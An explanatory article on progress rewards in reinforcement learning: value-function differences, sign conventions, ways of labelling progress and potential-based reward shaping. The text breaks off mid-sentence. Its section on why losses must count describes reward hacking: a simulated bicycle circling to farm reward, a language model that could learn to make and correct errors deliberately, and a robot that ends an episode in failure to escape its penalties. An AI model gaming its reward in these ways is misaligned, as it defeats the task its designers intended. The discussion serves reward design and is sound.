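# Progress rewards: using changes in a learned value function as a training signal

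## What a progress signal is and how its sign works

A progress reward is a training signal for an artificial agent. After each step, a model estimates how likely the agent is to succeed from its current state. The reward is the change in that estimate since the previous step, so it is positive when the estimate rises and negative when it falls. Progress rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers apply them to language models that work through a mathematics problem or operate software over many steps, and to robots that handle objects.

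Researchers all calculate a progress signal by subtracting an earlier value estimate from a later one, but they disagree about how to use it. Some would use it only to speed up learning towards a goal that a separate reward already defines. Others measure progress by the change in a second agent's chances of success rather than those of the agent in training. More sceptical researchers think that agents exploit learned estimates too easily, so designers should cap any reward built on them or rely on the final result.

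### A reward that comes only at the end

In many tasks, the only trusted judgement comes at the end, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference or whether a cup is on the shelf. Researchers call a reward based on this judgement an outcome reward. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on mathematics with a simple outcome reward of 1 if the text of the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

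Suppose a solution has forty lines and the only mistake is in line twelve. The solution gets a reward of 0, which applies equally to all forty lines. Over many attempts, the agent can still learn which lines are good, because they appear more often in successful solutions than bad lines do, but this is slow. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that an agent with such a sparse reward may need hundreds of thousands of exploratory episodes, or complete attempts. If the agent never solves a problem, every attempt gets 0 and it has nothing to learn from. A progress reward gives the agent a number at every step.

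### States, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes an agent that repeatedly acts on an environment and observes the result. The situation at one step is the *state*, written s. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action, a. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

Setlur and colleagues define a language model's state as the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and its action as the next line. Adding a given line to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. This isn't true for a robot, because the same push may slide a cup one time and tip it over another time.

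The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Designers often multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's weight. The arithmetic below uses γ = 1 unless otherwise noted.

Three quantities build on the return:

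- The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s if a stated policy acts from there on.
- The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the stated policy takes over afterwards.
- The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average.

When the only reward is a 1 for success and γ = 1, every return is either 1 or 0, so V(s) is the probability of success. A value of 0.40 means that the policy would succeed about 40 times if it were started from this state 100 times. A state has a value only relative to a policy. The same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 if a professional mathematician is completing it and 0.1 if a beginner is.

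Nobody can compute V exactly for a large language model or a robot in a kitchen, so a trained network, the *learned value function*, estimates it with some error. To keep the definitions simple, we assume for now that the values are exact.

### Progress as a difference of values

Write s for the state before a step and s′ for the state after it. The progress signal is

progress = V(s′) − V(s).

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes differences of this type as a discrete-time derivative along the agent's path. The signal measures how much the value estimate changes from one step to the next, regardless of how high the estimate is.

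The distinction between slope and height affects which partial solutions a search keeps. Setlur and colleagues give an example using beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways and retains the most promising results. The model extends a strong-looking partial solution with a step that lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a weaker-looking one with a step that raises its chance by 0.20. A search that ranks by the height of Q keeps the first and discards the second, because Q combines the quality of the step with the promise of the position it started from. Subtracting V(s) removes the effect of the starting position and leaves how much the step changed the chance of success.

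Height also makes a poor reward for reaching a goal, for a different reason. If an agent earned V itself at every step, it could sit in a state worth 0.70 and collect 0.70 per step for as long as the episode lasted. Sitting there earns no progress reward. (Paying for height is fine when staying put is the task. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*, a 2024 paper on steering a simulated bicycle along a path, uses a reward that is larger the closer the bicycle is to the path, and staying close is exactly what the designers want.)

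Readers who know reinforcement learning will recognise the progress signal as a close relative of the *temporal-difference error*,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the task reward for the step. Before the end of an episode with only an outcome reward, r is 0, so with γ = 1 the two are identical. At the last step there is a choice of bookkeeping. One can give every finished state a value of 0 and let the outcome enter as r = 1, or give a finished and correct solution a value of 1 and leave r out. Either way a successful last step scores 1 − V(s). Doing both counts the success twice.

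The temporal-difference error is normally used to train the value function. If the estimate was 0.40 before a step and is 0.60 after it, the earlier estimate may have been too low, and the algorithm raises it slightly. Adamczyk and colleagues write the training loss for action values as the square of this kind of discrepancy. A progress reward uses the same number to score the step instead. These two interpretations of the rise can't both be entirely right, because either the step improved the position or the earlier estimate was wrong, and the difference alone doesn't show which.

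How progress relates to the advantage depends on the environment. In text, the action determines the next state, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′), and the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) is exactly the progress. Setlur and colleagues define progress this way. For a robot, chance also affects the next state, so progress equals the advantage only on average. For example, a push from a state worth 0.60 might lead to a state worth 0.70 eight times in ten and otherwise leave the cup on its side, in a state worth 0.20. Its action value is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, so its advantage is 0, which means the push is no better or worse than what the policy does on average. But the robot's progress on any single push is either +0.10 or −0.40.

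### Why average progress is zero

Suppose that V is exact and belongs to the very policy that is acting. Then progress averages to zero in every state before the end. The reason is almost a matter of definition. The chance of success now is the average of the chances of success one step later, weighted by how often the policy takes each step:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a),

and so the expected value of V(s′) − V(s) is 0.

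For example, a language model in a state worth 0.60 might write a sound next line with probability 0.75, reaching a state worth 0.70, or a faulty line with probability 0.25, reaching a state worth 0.30. The average value of the next state is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as the current value. The sound line scores +0.10 and the faulty line scores −0.30, and these scores average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

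A positive value therefore means that a line was better than expected from this policy in this state. A line that scores +0.10 for a beginner may score 0 for an expert who writes it routinely. The score can also change as a single agent trains. If the model in the example learns to write the sound line every time, the value of the state before it rises to 0.70, and the line then earns 0 instead of +0.10, provided that the value estimates are kept up to date.

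Both conditions are needed. If the value function describes an earlier and weaker version of the policy, the current policy will keep doing better than the estimates, and average progress will be positive. If the estimates are systematically wrong, the average can be positive or negative. A persistent average well away from zero is therefore an easily computed sign that the estimates are wrong or belong to another policy. Discounting also produces a slight upward drift, which the discounted form, γV(s′) − V(s), removes.

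### One episode in numbers

Suppose a language model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It starts with a 0.40 chance of answering correctly, and it writes four lines. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Line | What the model writes | Value before | Value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
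| 2 | So the answer should be 33 + 20 = 53 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | But the 6 multiples of 15 are in both counts | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 53 − 6 = 47, which is the final answer | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The four differences sum to 0.60, which is the last value minus the first (1.00 − 0.40). The middle values, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.70, cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

With an outcome reward alone, the episode gets a single 1 for the correct answer, and line 2 gets the same credit as the other lines. The progress signal gives line 2 a negative reward. A failed attempt at the same problem would end at a value of 0, for a total progress reward of 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Since the model succeeds four times in ten, the total must average 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0 over many attempts.

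### The sign convention

In this convention the sign is positive for progress, negative for degradation and zero for a stall. How the sign affects behaviour depends on the training algorithm. The most common family, policy-gradient methods, works roughly by finding the change to the network that would make each step the agent took more probable, then applying that change in proportion to a weight. A positive weight makes the step more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. When the advantage is the weight, the agent learns from steps that fail to make progress as well as from steps that succeed. Setlur and colleagues credit the negative weights with speeding up training.

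A line that only restates the problem doesn't change the chance of success, so it scores 0. This is sometimes a problem, because an agent under no time pressure can pad its work without losing reward. To discourage padding, designers can use a discount factor or subtract a small penalty at each step, though a penalty has risks of its own, as an example below will show.

The order of subtraction reverses when the model predicts something that ought to go down. Many systems, especially in robotics, estimate a cost: the distance to the target, say, or the number of steps remaining. If a robot goes from 12 metres away to 9 metres away, after minus before gives −3, although the robot has plainly made progress. For a cost C the signal has to be

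progress = C(s) − C(s′),

before minus after. Kwon and colleagues define progress in this way, from a distance that reaches 0 when the task is complete. A planetary-rover simulator from 2020, the *RL STaR Platform* (2020), used a reward proportional to progress towards the current waypoint, positive when the rover moved closer and negative when it moved farther away. On arrival the rover received a bonus, which the designers computed as if it had covered half a metre in the last time step.

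It is safer to check whether higher or lower values mean success before reading the formula. The order of subtraction alone is not a reliable guide, because at least one method for language models subtracts the later score from the earlier one even though its scores rise with success. An agent trained with the wrong sign will learn to move away from its goal.

With the order of subtraction reversed for steps remaining, an average step no longer scores 0, as it does with success probabilities. Suppose C(s) is the exact expected number of steps remaining under the acting policy. C falls by 1 per step on average, so an average step scores +1. Subtracting 1 from each score makes a positive score mean "better than expected" again. The temporal-difference error does this automatically if the designer gives each step a task reward of −1 and sets V = −C. A step that cuts the expected remainder from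 12 to 9 then scores −1 + 12 − 9 = +2, because the remainder fell by two more steps than expected.

### Why losses must count in full

A progress signal should subtract losses as well as add gains, even though mistakes are a normal part of reaching a solution, because rewarding only gains can make an attempt with an error score higher than one without. In the episode above, a gains-only reward totals 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.90, while the full signal totals 0.60. An agent that went straight from 0.40 to 1.00 would receive only 0.60 under the gains-only reward, so the wrong turn in line 2 adds 0.30.

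Leaving falls in value unpenalized causes a worse problem when the agent can repeat itself. If it moves back and forth between a state with value 0.60 and a state with value 0.30, each round brings no penalty for the fall and a reward of 0.30 for the rise, and the agent ends where it began. Adding a final reward of 1 for success does not prevent this. From the state with value 0.60, finishing at once earns 1.40 (0.40 of progress plus the final 1), while five rounds of looping earn 1.50. Discounting at the usual settings does not prevent it either, since an endless loop is still worth about 15 with γ = 0.99. If the episode has a time limit, the agent earns the most by looping until just before the limit and then finishing, so the episode counts as a success even though the agent wasted nearly all of its time.

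A language model's value can fall and rise repeatedly, even though its text only grows and so it never returns to an earlier state. When the model writes a false line, its chances of success drop, and when it retracts the line, they recover. This can happen any number of times. The 53 in the worked example was an unintentional error, but a reward that counted only gains would give the model an incentive to learn to make such errors deliberately and then correct them.

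A progress reward is neutral only if it counts losses and gains equally. If it subtracts only a fraction c of each fall, a round of the loop still earns 0.30 × (1 − c), which is positive for any c below 1. Undercounting losses also distorts the reward when there is no loop. In the earlier example, where the model writes a sound line three times in four, gains and losses each average 0.075 per step. Ordinary conduct therefore earns 0 on average when both count in full, but 0.075 per step when losses are ignored, and it would earn more if the values swung more widely. Counting losses at more than their full size stops the loop, but it gives ordinary conduct a negative average reward and favours steps that leave the estimate unchanged.

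In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, but there was no penalty for riding away, according to *Reward Shaping*, a set of personal notes by FF (2021). The agent learned to ride in circles, which, as described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), allowed it to collect reward indefinitely without completing the task.

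This works like the loop between 0.60 and 0.30. On every lap of a ring 40 metres across, far from its goal, a bicycle gets about 40 metres closer and then the same distance farther away. Each lap earns reward for 40 metres of progress if moving away is not penalized, and no net reward if it is penalized in full. The reward used a distance, not a learned value function, so bad estimates did not cause the failure, and the bicycle would still circle if progress were measured perfectly.

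A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in this kind of extra reward to a common cause. The rewards were not differences of a potential function, which assigns one number to each state. A gains-only reward fails this test. An agent that travels round a loop returns to the same state and the same number, so the differences must sum to zero, but the gains-only reward sums to 0.30.

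Signed progress rewards date back to at least the mid-1990s. Adamczyk and colleagues trace reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, back to Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*. Maja Mataric worked with physical robots, which had noisy sensors and time for only a limited number of trials. Her solution included progress estimators, which Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, defines as functions that give "positive or negative reinforcement" according to immediate, measurable progress towards a specific goal.

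She argued that progress estimators, besides speeding up learning, make a learner less sensitive to intermittent errors, encourage exploration, reduce thrashing, and lower the odds that inappropriate behaviour is rewarded because it happened to reach the goal. The last point anticipates a current complaint about outcome rewards for language models, which give full reward to a solution with faulty steps if its final answer happens to be right. She tested the approach on four wheeled robots that learned to forage for pucks. Over twenty trials, she compared it with the same set of rewards without the estimators, and with a standard learning algorithm that received a reward only when a robot dropped a puck in the home region. Her estimators were functions that drew on a designer's knowledge of the task. Today's systems use a learned value function instead, which spares the designer that work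 but introduces the network's errors.

Some designers still reward only gains but prevent loops by other means. Kwon and colleagues reward a step from task stage q to stage q′ with max{0, d(q) − d(q′)}, where d is the distance to completion. They give this reward only if no path leads back from q′ to q, so the agent can collect each gain at most once. In their example, a robot on a grid must collect an orange flag and a blue flag and avoid a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag collected, 0 with both, and 15 once the robot touches the yellow flag, which ends the task in failure.

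Looping is impossible here, but ignoring losses of progress can still favor failure. Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that scaled the progress reward by 0.9 and added a lingering penalty of one tenth of the current distance for every step spent at the same stage. They calculated the returns of three plans with γ = 0.9. Collecting both flags in twenty steps returns −1.33, and collecting only the blue flag before running out of time returns −1.15. Walking straight into the yellow flag in five steps returns −0.69, the best of the three, because failure ends the penalties. This failure raises the distance from 2 to 15, but the robot isn't penalized for the increase because the formula replaces every loss with 0. If the same reward had counted the full loss of 13, walking into the yellow flag would have returned about −8.4, by far the worst of the three. The half-finished plan would still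 have beaten the finished one because of discounting and the lingering penalty. Kwon and colleagues address that problem separately, by raising the distances of unfinished stages during training until completing the task gives the highest return.

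## How the value estimates are learned and what they measure

The arithmetic so far has used exact values. A network learns to estimate these values from labels, which are the numbers it should output for example states or pairs of states. Researchers make these labels in four main ways. They finish a partial solution many times and count the successes, measure how far into a successful demonstration a moment comes, label the change between two moments directly, or compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. The resulting numbers measure different things, though they can look alike on a graph.

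### Finishing a partial solution many times

If the value of a partial solution is its chance of success, one can estimate it by having a language model finish the solution several times and recording the share of completions that reach the right answer. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one made by random sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to label the steps of mathematics solutions without human annotators, and trained a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step, on the labels.

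Reinforcement learning with these step scores raised Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the school word problems of the GSM8K test and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH test. Those results are now dated, but Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, still describe the method, Monte Carlo estimation, as the standard workaround for labelling reasoning steps.

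The estimate is noisy when there are few completions. Suppose a line raises the true chance of success from 0.60 to 0.70, and we sample 8 completions before it and 8 after it. Each estimated success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/8), which is about 0.17 before the line and 0.16 after it. Progress is the difference between the two estimates, so their errors combine to give a standard error of about 0.24, more than twice the true progress of 0.10. The line gets a negative score about 25% of the time and a score of exactly zero about 19% of the time, even though it helps. Cutting the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 180 completions at each point, for every line of every solution.

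A network trained on many such labels smooths out much of this noise, because the shares are right on average. Wang and colleagues also describe a cruder label, 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does, which is not right on average. With 8 completions, a state worth 0.60 gets a 1 more than 99.9% of the time, and a state worth 0.30 gets one 94% of the time. The mistake in line 2 of the earlier worked example halved the chance of success, but it would barely change how often this label is 1. The crude label mostly records whether success is still possible, which may be enough to flag a hopeless line but is a poor basis for measuring progress.

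Because a value always belongs to a policy, even an exact share describes only the model that does the finishing, called the completer. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) works through a case in which a model must compute 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. Its first line gives 3x as 153,770, which is 100 too low. The label for that line is the share of ten completions, by the open model Llama-3-8B, that nevertheless arrive at the correct total of 335,306. A completer that recomputes the figure gives this false line a higher value than one that copies it forward. (Setlur and colleagues make deliberate use of this dependence when they measure progress under a separate prover policy.)

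Monte Carlo labels also require returning to the same state and trying again. For a written algebra solution, this takes only computing time. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't return to the state it was in before it sent an email or deleted a file. With a robot, a person would have to reset the scene for each of the 8 attempts, for example by putting spilled rice back in the bowl. Robotics has mostly turned to labels that require less work to collect.

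### Position in a successful demonstration

A video of a successfully completed task can be labeled by time, since it starts at the beginning of the task and ends with success. If the video has M frames, the label for frame i is i/M, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.30. This requires no human annotation or record of the robot's motor commands, and videos of human hands also work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe the common assumption behind these labels, which is that later states are closer to completion than earlier ones.

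The fraction i/M measures elapsed time. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows when this can stand in for a value. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, as in the earlier steps-remaining example, with no discounting. If each action leads to exactly one next state and the demonstrator is optimal, the value at each frame is exactly minus the number of frames left in the video. This value is not the chance of success, which under these conditions would be 1 at every frame.

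Real demonstrations violate these conditions. If the demonstrator pauses for 20 frames out of 100, the label rises by 0.20 while nothing happens. Uncertainty about the outcome causes a larger error. A robot might spend frames 0 to 80 carrying a key to a lock and frames 80 to 100 fitting it. If it never drops the key but fits it only half the time, its chance of success stays at 0.50 throughout the carry, while the label climbs from 0 to 0.80. The fitting, which determines whether the robot succeeds, accounts for the last 0.20.

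Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, correct part of this with human annotation. Annotators mark the keyframes that divide a demonstration into sub-tasks. The method then samples the same number of states from each sub-task and numbers the combined sequence from 0 to M. With two sub-tasks, carrying and fitting, each would cover half the scale however long it took. The labels now reflect a human judgement about the parts of the task, but within each part they still depend on elapsed time. Giving each sub-task an equal share of the scale is a convention, not a measurement of difficulty.

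A camera image may also fail to show how far along the robot is. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reaches out to open a drawer and later pulls back after putting something inside. The hand looks the same at both moments, but the first is 4 steps from the goal and the second is 1. A network given single frames will learn the average, 2.5, for both. Giving it a short history of frames lets it distinguish the two moments.

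Despite these problems, elapsed time can be a useful training signal. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the time between two frames as a share of the whole video. They then rewarded simulated robot arms with the prediction for each pair of adjacent frames, plus a reward for success. The arms reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten tasks within 200,000 interactions per task. However, the 100 demonstrations for each task came from scripted controllers, which are among the steadiest demonstrators.

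### Predicting the change between two observations

Instead of estimating two values and subtracting, a network can look at two images and output the change. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this kind, VLAC, which takes a before image, an after image and a description of the task. For a successful demonstration of length T, a segment that starts at frame i and lasts Δt frames gets the target

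c = Δt / (T − i),

the segment's length divided by the time remaining when it starts. In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 40 scores 20/80 = +0.25. Going from frame 60 to frame 80 takes just as long and scores 20/40 = +0.50, because less of the task is left.

The target needs no global starting point, so a clip that begins halfway through a task is as usable as a complete one. Zhai and colleagues explicitly assume that progress rises with time in an efficient demonstration. They relax this assumption for pauses by setting the target to 0 when fewer than 1% of the pixels differ between two frames. They also set it to 0 in 5% of the samples, which they pair with the description of another task so that the model has to use the instruction.

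Showing the model pairs of frames in reverse order provides negative examples. The formula gives −20/60 = −0.33 for going from frame 40 back to frame 20. Taken literally, it has no fixed lower limit, and going from frame 90 back to frame 20 would score −70/10 = −7. A more basic limitation is that a successful video played backwards differs from a real failure. For example, the reversed video shows a cup returning neatly from the shelf to the table, whereas a robot that fails is more likely to knock the cup over.

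VLAC distinguished successful from failed attempts to some extent on a dataset containing both. Zhai and colleagues measured how well the order of its progress estimates matched the order of the frames. They ran each video forwards and backwards and combined the results into one score, where 1 means perfect agreement. Given one reference example of the task, the model scored 0.89 on successful videos and 0.44 on failed ones. Its individual judgements separated the two groups less clearly. It classified 35% of the changes in failed videos as negative, compared with 20% in successful ones.

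*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also labels real failures. The system controls dexterous robot hands by proposing several actions, predicting the video that would follow each, and scoring the predictions. Segments of successful attempts get VLAC's target, while segments of failed attempts or behaviour unrelated to the task get its negative, −Δt/(T − t), where t is the segment's starting frame.

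The size of this penalty depends on how late the segment comes in the recording, not on how serious the error was. A segment near the end of a failed attempt scores close to −1 whether the robot dropped the bulb or missed the socket by a millimetre. The formula also doesn't account for when the error occurred, so it penalizes a good reach if the attempt later fails.

When the two kinds of label are mixed, the average target carries some information about the chance of success, unlike the pure clock. If a share p of similar-looking training segments come from successes and the rest from failures of the same length, the average target is (2p − 1) × Δt/(T − t). This is positive if most of these attempts succeeded, zero if half did and negative if most failed. But p depends on how many failures the researchers chose to include, so it may not match the success rate of the robot being trained.

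The gains on real robots were modest. Over two tasks with 20 attempts each, the average success rate rose from 65.0% (26 successes) to 72.5% when Bi and colleagues trained the policy on the scores, and to 75.0% (30 successes) when they also used the scores to choose among proposed actions.

### Hops: a share of what is left or of what has been done

Tan and colleagues also predict changes, but treat losses differently. They start from the position label Φ = i/M described above and define a "hop" from a state with progress Φ to a state with progress Φ′:

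- for a gain, hop = (Φ′ − Φ) / (1 − Φ), the share of the remaining distance that the robot has covered;
- for a loss, hop = (Φ′ − Φ) / Φ, the share of the distance already covered that the robot has given back.

A robot that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 gains 0.20 of the remaining 0.40, for a hop of +0.50. If it slips back from 0.80 to 0.60, it loses 0.20 of the 0.80 it had covered, for a hop of −0.25. For gains, the formula is the same as VLAC's target, except that progress is measured on the sub-task scale instead of by elapsed time. For losses, the hop can't go below −1, its value when the robot loses all its progress, whereas VLAC's formula has no such limit.

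The label is indirect because small errors build up, a general problem with chaining pairwise comparisons that Zhang and colleagues note. If a network predicts raw differences, a long chain of slight overestimates can take a robot's estimated progress past 100%. Hops can't do this, because each gain is a fraction of what remains, but the estimate can still be badly wrong between 0% and 100%. A robot that stands still for 100 steps and gets a false hop of +0.01 at each one will appear to have completed 63% of the task. Tan and colleagues therefore average the chained estimate with two others, one that compares the current state with the start and one that compares it with the goal.

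Raw hops should not serve as rewards. The round trip from 0.60 to 0.80 and back would earn 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the robot could repeat it forever, like the circling bicycle. The net reward for such a loop is positive when the two progress values add up to more than 1 and negative when they add up to less. Tan and colleagues convert each hop back into progress, so the round trip earns nothing. If Φ is the progress before the hop, a gain adds the hop times (1 − Φ), here 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and a loss subtracts the size of the hop times Φ, here 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

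### Comparing a trained model with its reference

The fourth recipe needs no new labels and no separate value model. Reinforcement learning makes some of a language model's choices more likely and others less likely, and in June 2026 Oh and colleagues proposed using these changes to score each choice. For every token, or piece of text, that an agent writes, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model from which training started, then take the logarithm. They call this score the progress advantage. It is log 2 = +0.69 if training doubled the token's probability, and −1.39 if training cut it to a quarter.

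The derivation starts from the usual training objective, which rewards the model but penalizes it for drifting away from the reference, π_ref. At each step the model receives the reward minus β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, less the future penalties. The best policy in state s maximizes the average of Q(s, a) minus the penalty for the current step, and the solution is

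π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy thus keeps the reference's habits but tilts them towards actions with a high Q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s).

Substituting this solution into the objective shows that β log Z(s) is the state's value, V(s), so the right-hand side is the advantage, Q − V.

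This works even when the environment is unpredictable, because Q averages over what might happen next. In the earlier example of the pushed cup, a change in value scores the outcome of each push, whereas the log-ratio scores the decision to push.

"Advantage" has a slightly different meaning here, though. The ordinary advantage averages to zero under the acting policy, but this one doesn't because V includes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy chooses between two actions evenly and training shifts the odds to 80:20, the scores are +0.47 and −0.92, which average to +0.19 at the new odds. A score of zero means that training didn't change the action's probability, not that the action was average.

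The assumption that the trained model has reached the optimum matters more. If training stopped early or never explored some action, the ratio reflects that history instead of Q. Oh and colleagues admit that the assumption is "barely falsifiable" for public models, since developers seldom release their training details. They extend the argument to training methods without an explicit penalty by showing that a model stays close to its reference if no probability changes by more than a small factor. However, a model can stay close to its reference without being optimal, and these methods usually limit each update relative to the previous version of the model, so the model can still drift far from the reference over a long run.

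Outsiders often don't have the true reference either. To test how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. When they computed the score with the true reference, the chosen attempt was always successful. When they used the publicly available base model instead, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random choice.

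On more realistic tasks, two small open models made eight attempts at each task, and the score was used to pick one. Averaged over four benchmarks of tool use, online shopping and customer service, the chosen attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time for one model and 62.1% for the other, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random pick. But on two of the four benchmarks, the chosen attempt did no better than a single attempt in which the model always wrote its most probable token.

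These figures also somewhat overstate the method's performance. The headline results use whichever of 25 ways to combine token scores into a score for a whole attempt worked best for each model and benchmark. With one fixed combination, the method still ranked first of eight, but by a smaller margin. When the task was to predict whether an airline-service agent would succeed, the score did better than the alternatives for most models, but there were only 50 tasks. For one model, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general, and they used the score to judge finished attempts, not as a reward for training.

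### Which of these is a chance of success?

The example of the robot with the key shows how much the labels can differ. The table gives scores for frames 60 to 80, while the robot carries the key the last part of the way and its chance of success stays at 0.50.

| Label | Score for frames 60 to 80 |
|---|---|
| Change in the chance of success | 0.00 |
| Change in the share of frames elapsed | +0.20 |
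| VLAC's target | +0.50 |
| Motus2's target, if the attempt later fails at frame 100 | −0.50 |
| Hop, with carrying and fitting as equal sub-tasks | +0.20 |

Only Monte Carlo labels directly estimate the quantity in the first row, and they estimate it for the completer. Elapsed time, VLAC's target and the hop measure how much of a typical successful run the robot has completed. This usually rises along with the chance of success, because a robot that has got further has fewer chances left to fail. Motus2's labels combine elapsed time with the outcome. The log-ratio measures how much better an action is for whatever reward the developers used in training. That is a difference in the chance of success only if they rewarded success at this kind of task and the penalty for drifting was small. The log-ratio does not measure how likely the agent is to succeed overall.

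The usual test of a robot reward model doesn't distinguish these quantities. It checks whether later frames of successful demonstrations score higher than earlier ones. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that any score that rises with time will pass. The paper tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the robot moved without having any effect, put an object in the wrong place, or achieved something and then undid it. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but the step-by-step scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task.

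The difference also affects how to check a model for errors. Persistent drift is a warning sign if the value is meant to be the true chance of success, but a score based on elapsed time is designed to drift upwards. For example, a robot that exactly repeats a 100-frame demonstration earns +0.01 at every frame. The average change in such a score can be used to detect bad estimates only after subtracting the pace of the demonstration.

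## The view that progress should speed learning without changing the goal

Few of the learned scores described so far estimate the chance of success, and those that do are noisy. On one view of progress rewards, this matters less than it seems, because designers can keep the task reward and add the change in the learned score in a particular form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Errors in the score can then slow training, but they can't change the agent's goal.

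### The invariance theorem

The case for this view starts with a proof by Ng and colleagues. They considered a designer who adds an extra reward F to the task reward at every step, and showed that the optimal policies stay the same if

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the task's discount factor, and the potential function Φ can be any bounded function. If Φ is a learned value function, F is the discounted progress signal.

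The proof uses telescoping, the same cancellation that made the four lines of the counting problem sum to the last value minus the first. Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, so after n steps only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. Because Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0 as n grows. (If the episode ends, the final state needs a potential of 0 to give the same result.) The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

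Averaging over the paths that can follow an action a in state s gives the shaped action value:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best. The term is also the same whichever policy the agent follows afterwards, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies from a given state, including suboptimal ones. Both results hold even if Φ is inaccurate.

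A small example shows how a bad potential gets corrected. A robot stands at a fork, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The left path leads to a corridor and, one step later, to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. The right path leads to a dead end where the robot can only wait. A badly trained model gives the fork a potential of 0.5, the corridor 0.1 and the dead end 0.8.

Going left earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.41 on the first step. The second step earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, or 0.81 after discounting, for a total of 0.40. Going right earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.22 on the first step, but each step of waiting then earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. If the robot waits forever, these penalties have a discounted total of −0.72, so going right returns −0.50. Going left therefore returns 0.90 more than going right, which is the same gap as without shaping, when the returns are 0.90 and 0.

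Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The reward for the circling bicycle was one such change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper, extends the theorem by characterising all changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Designers who know their task well may therefore have other safe options, but a difference of potentials is safe without that knowledge.

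### What a good potential does

Since every bounded potential is safe, designers can choose one purely for speed. Ng and colleagues suggested V*, the value function of the best possible policy, as the ideal. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for an action is

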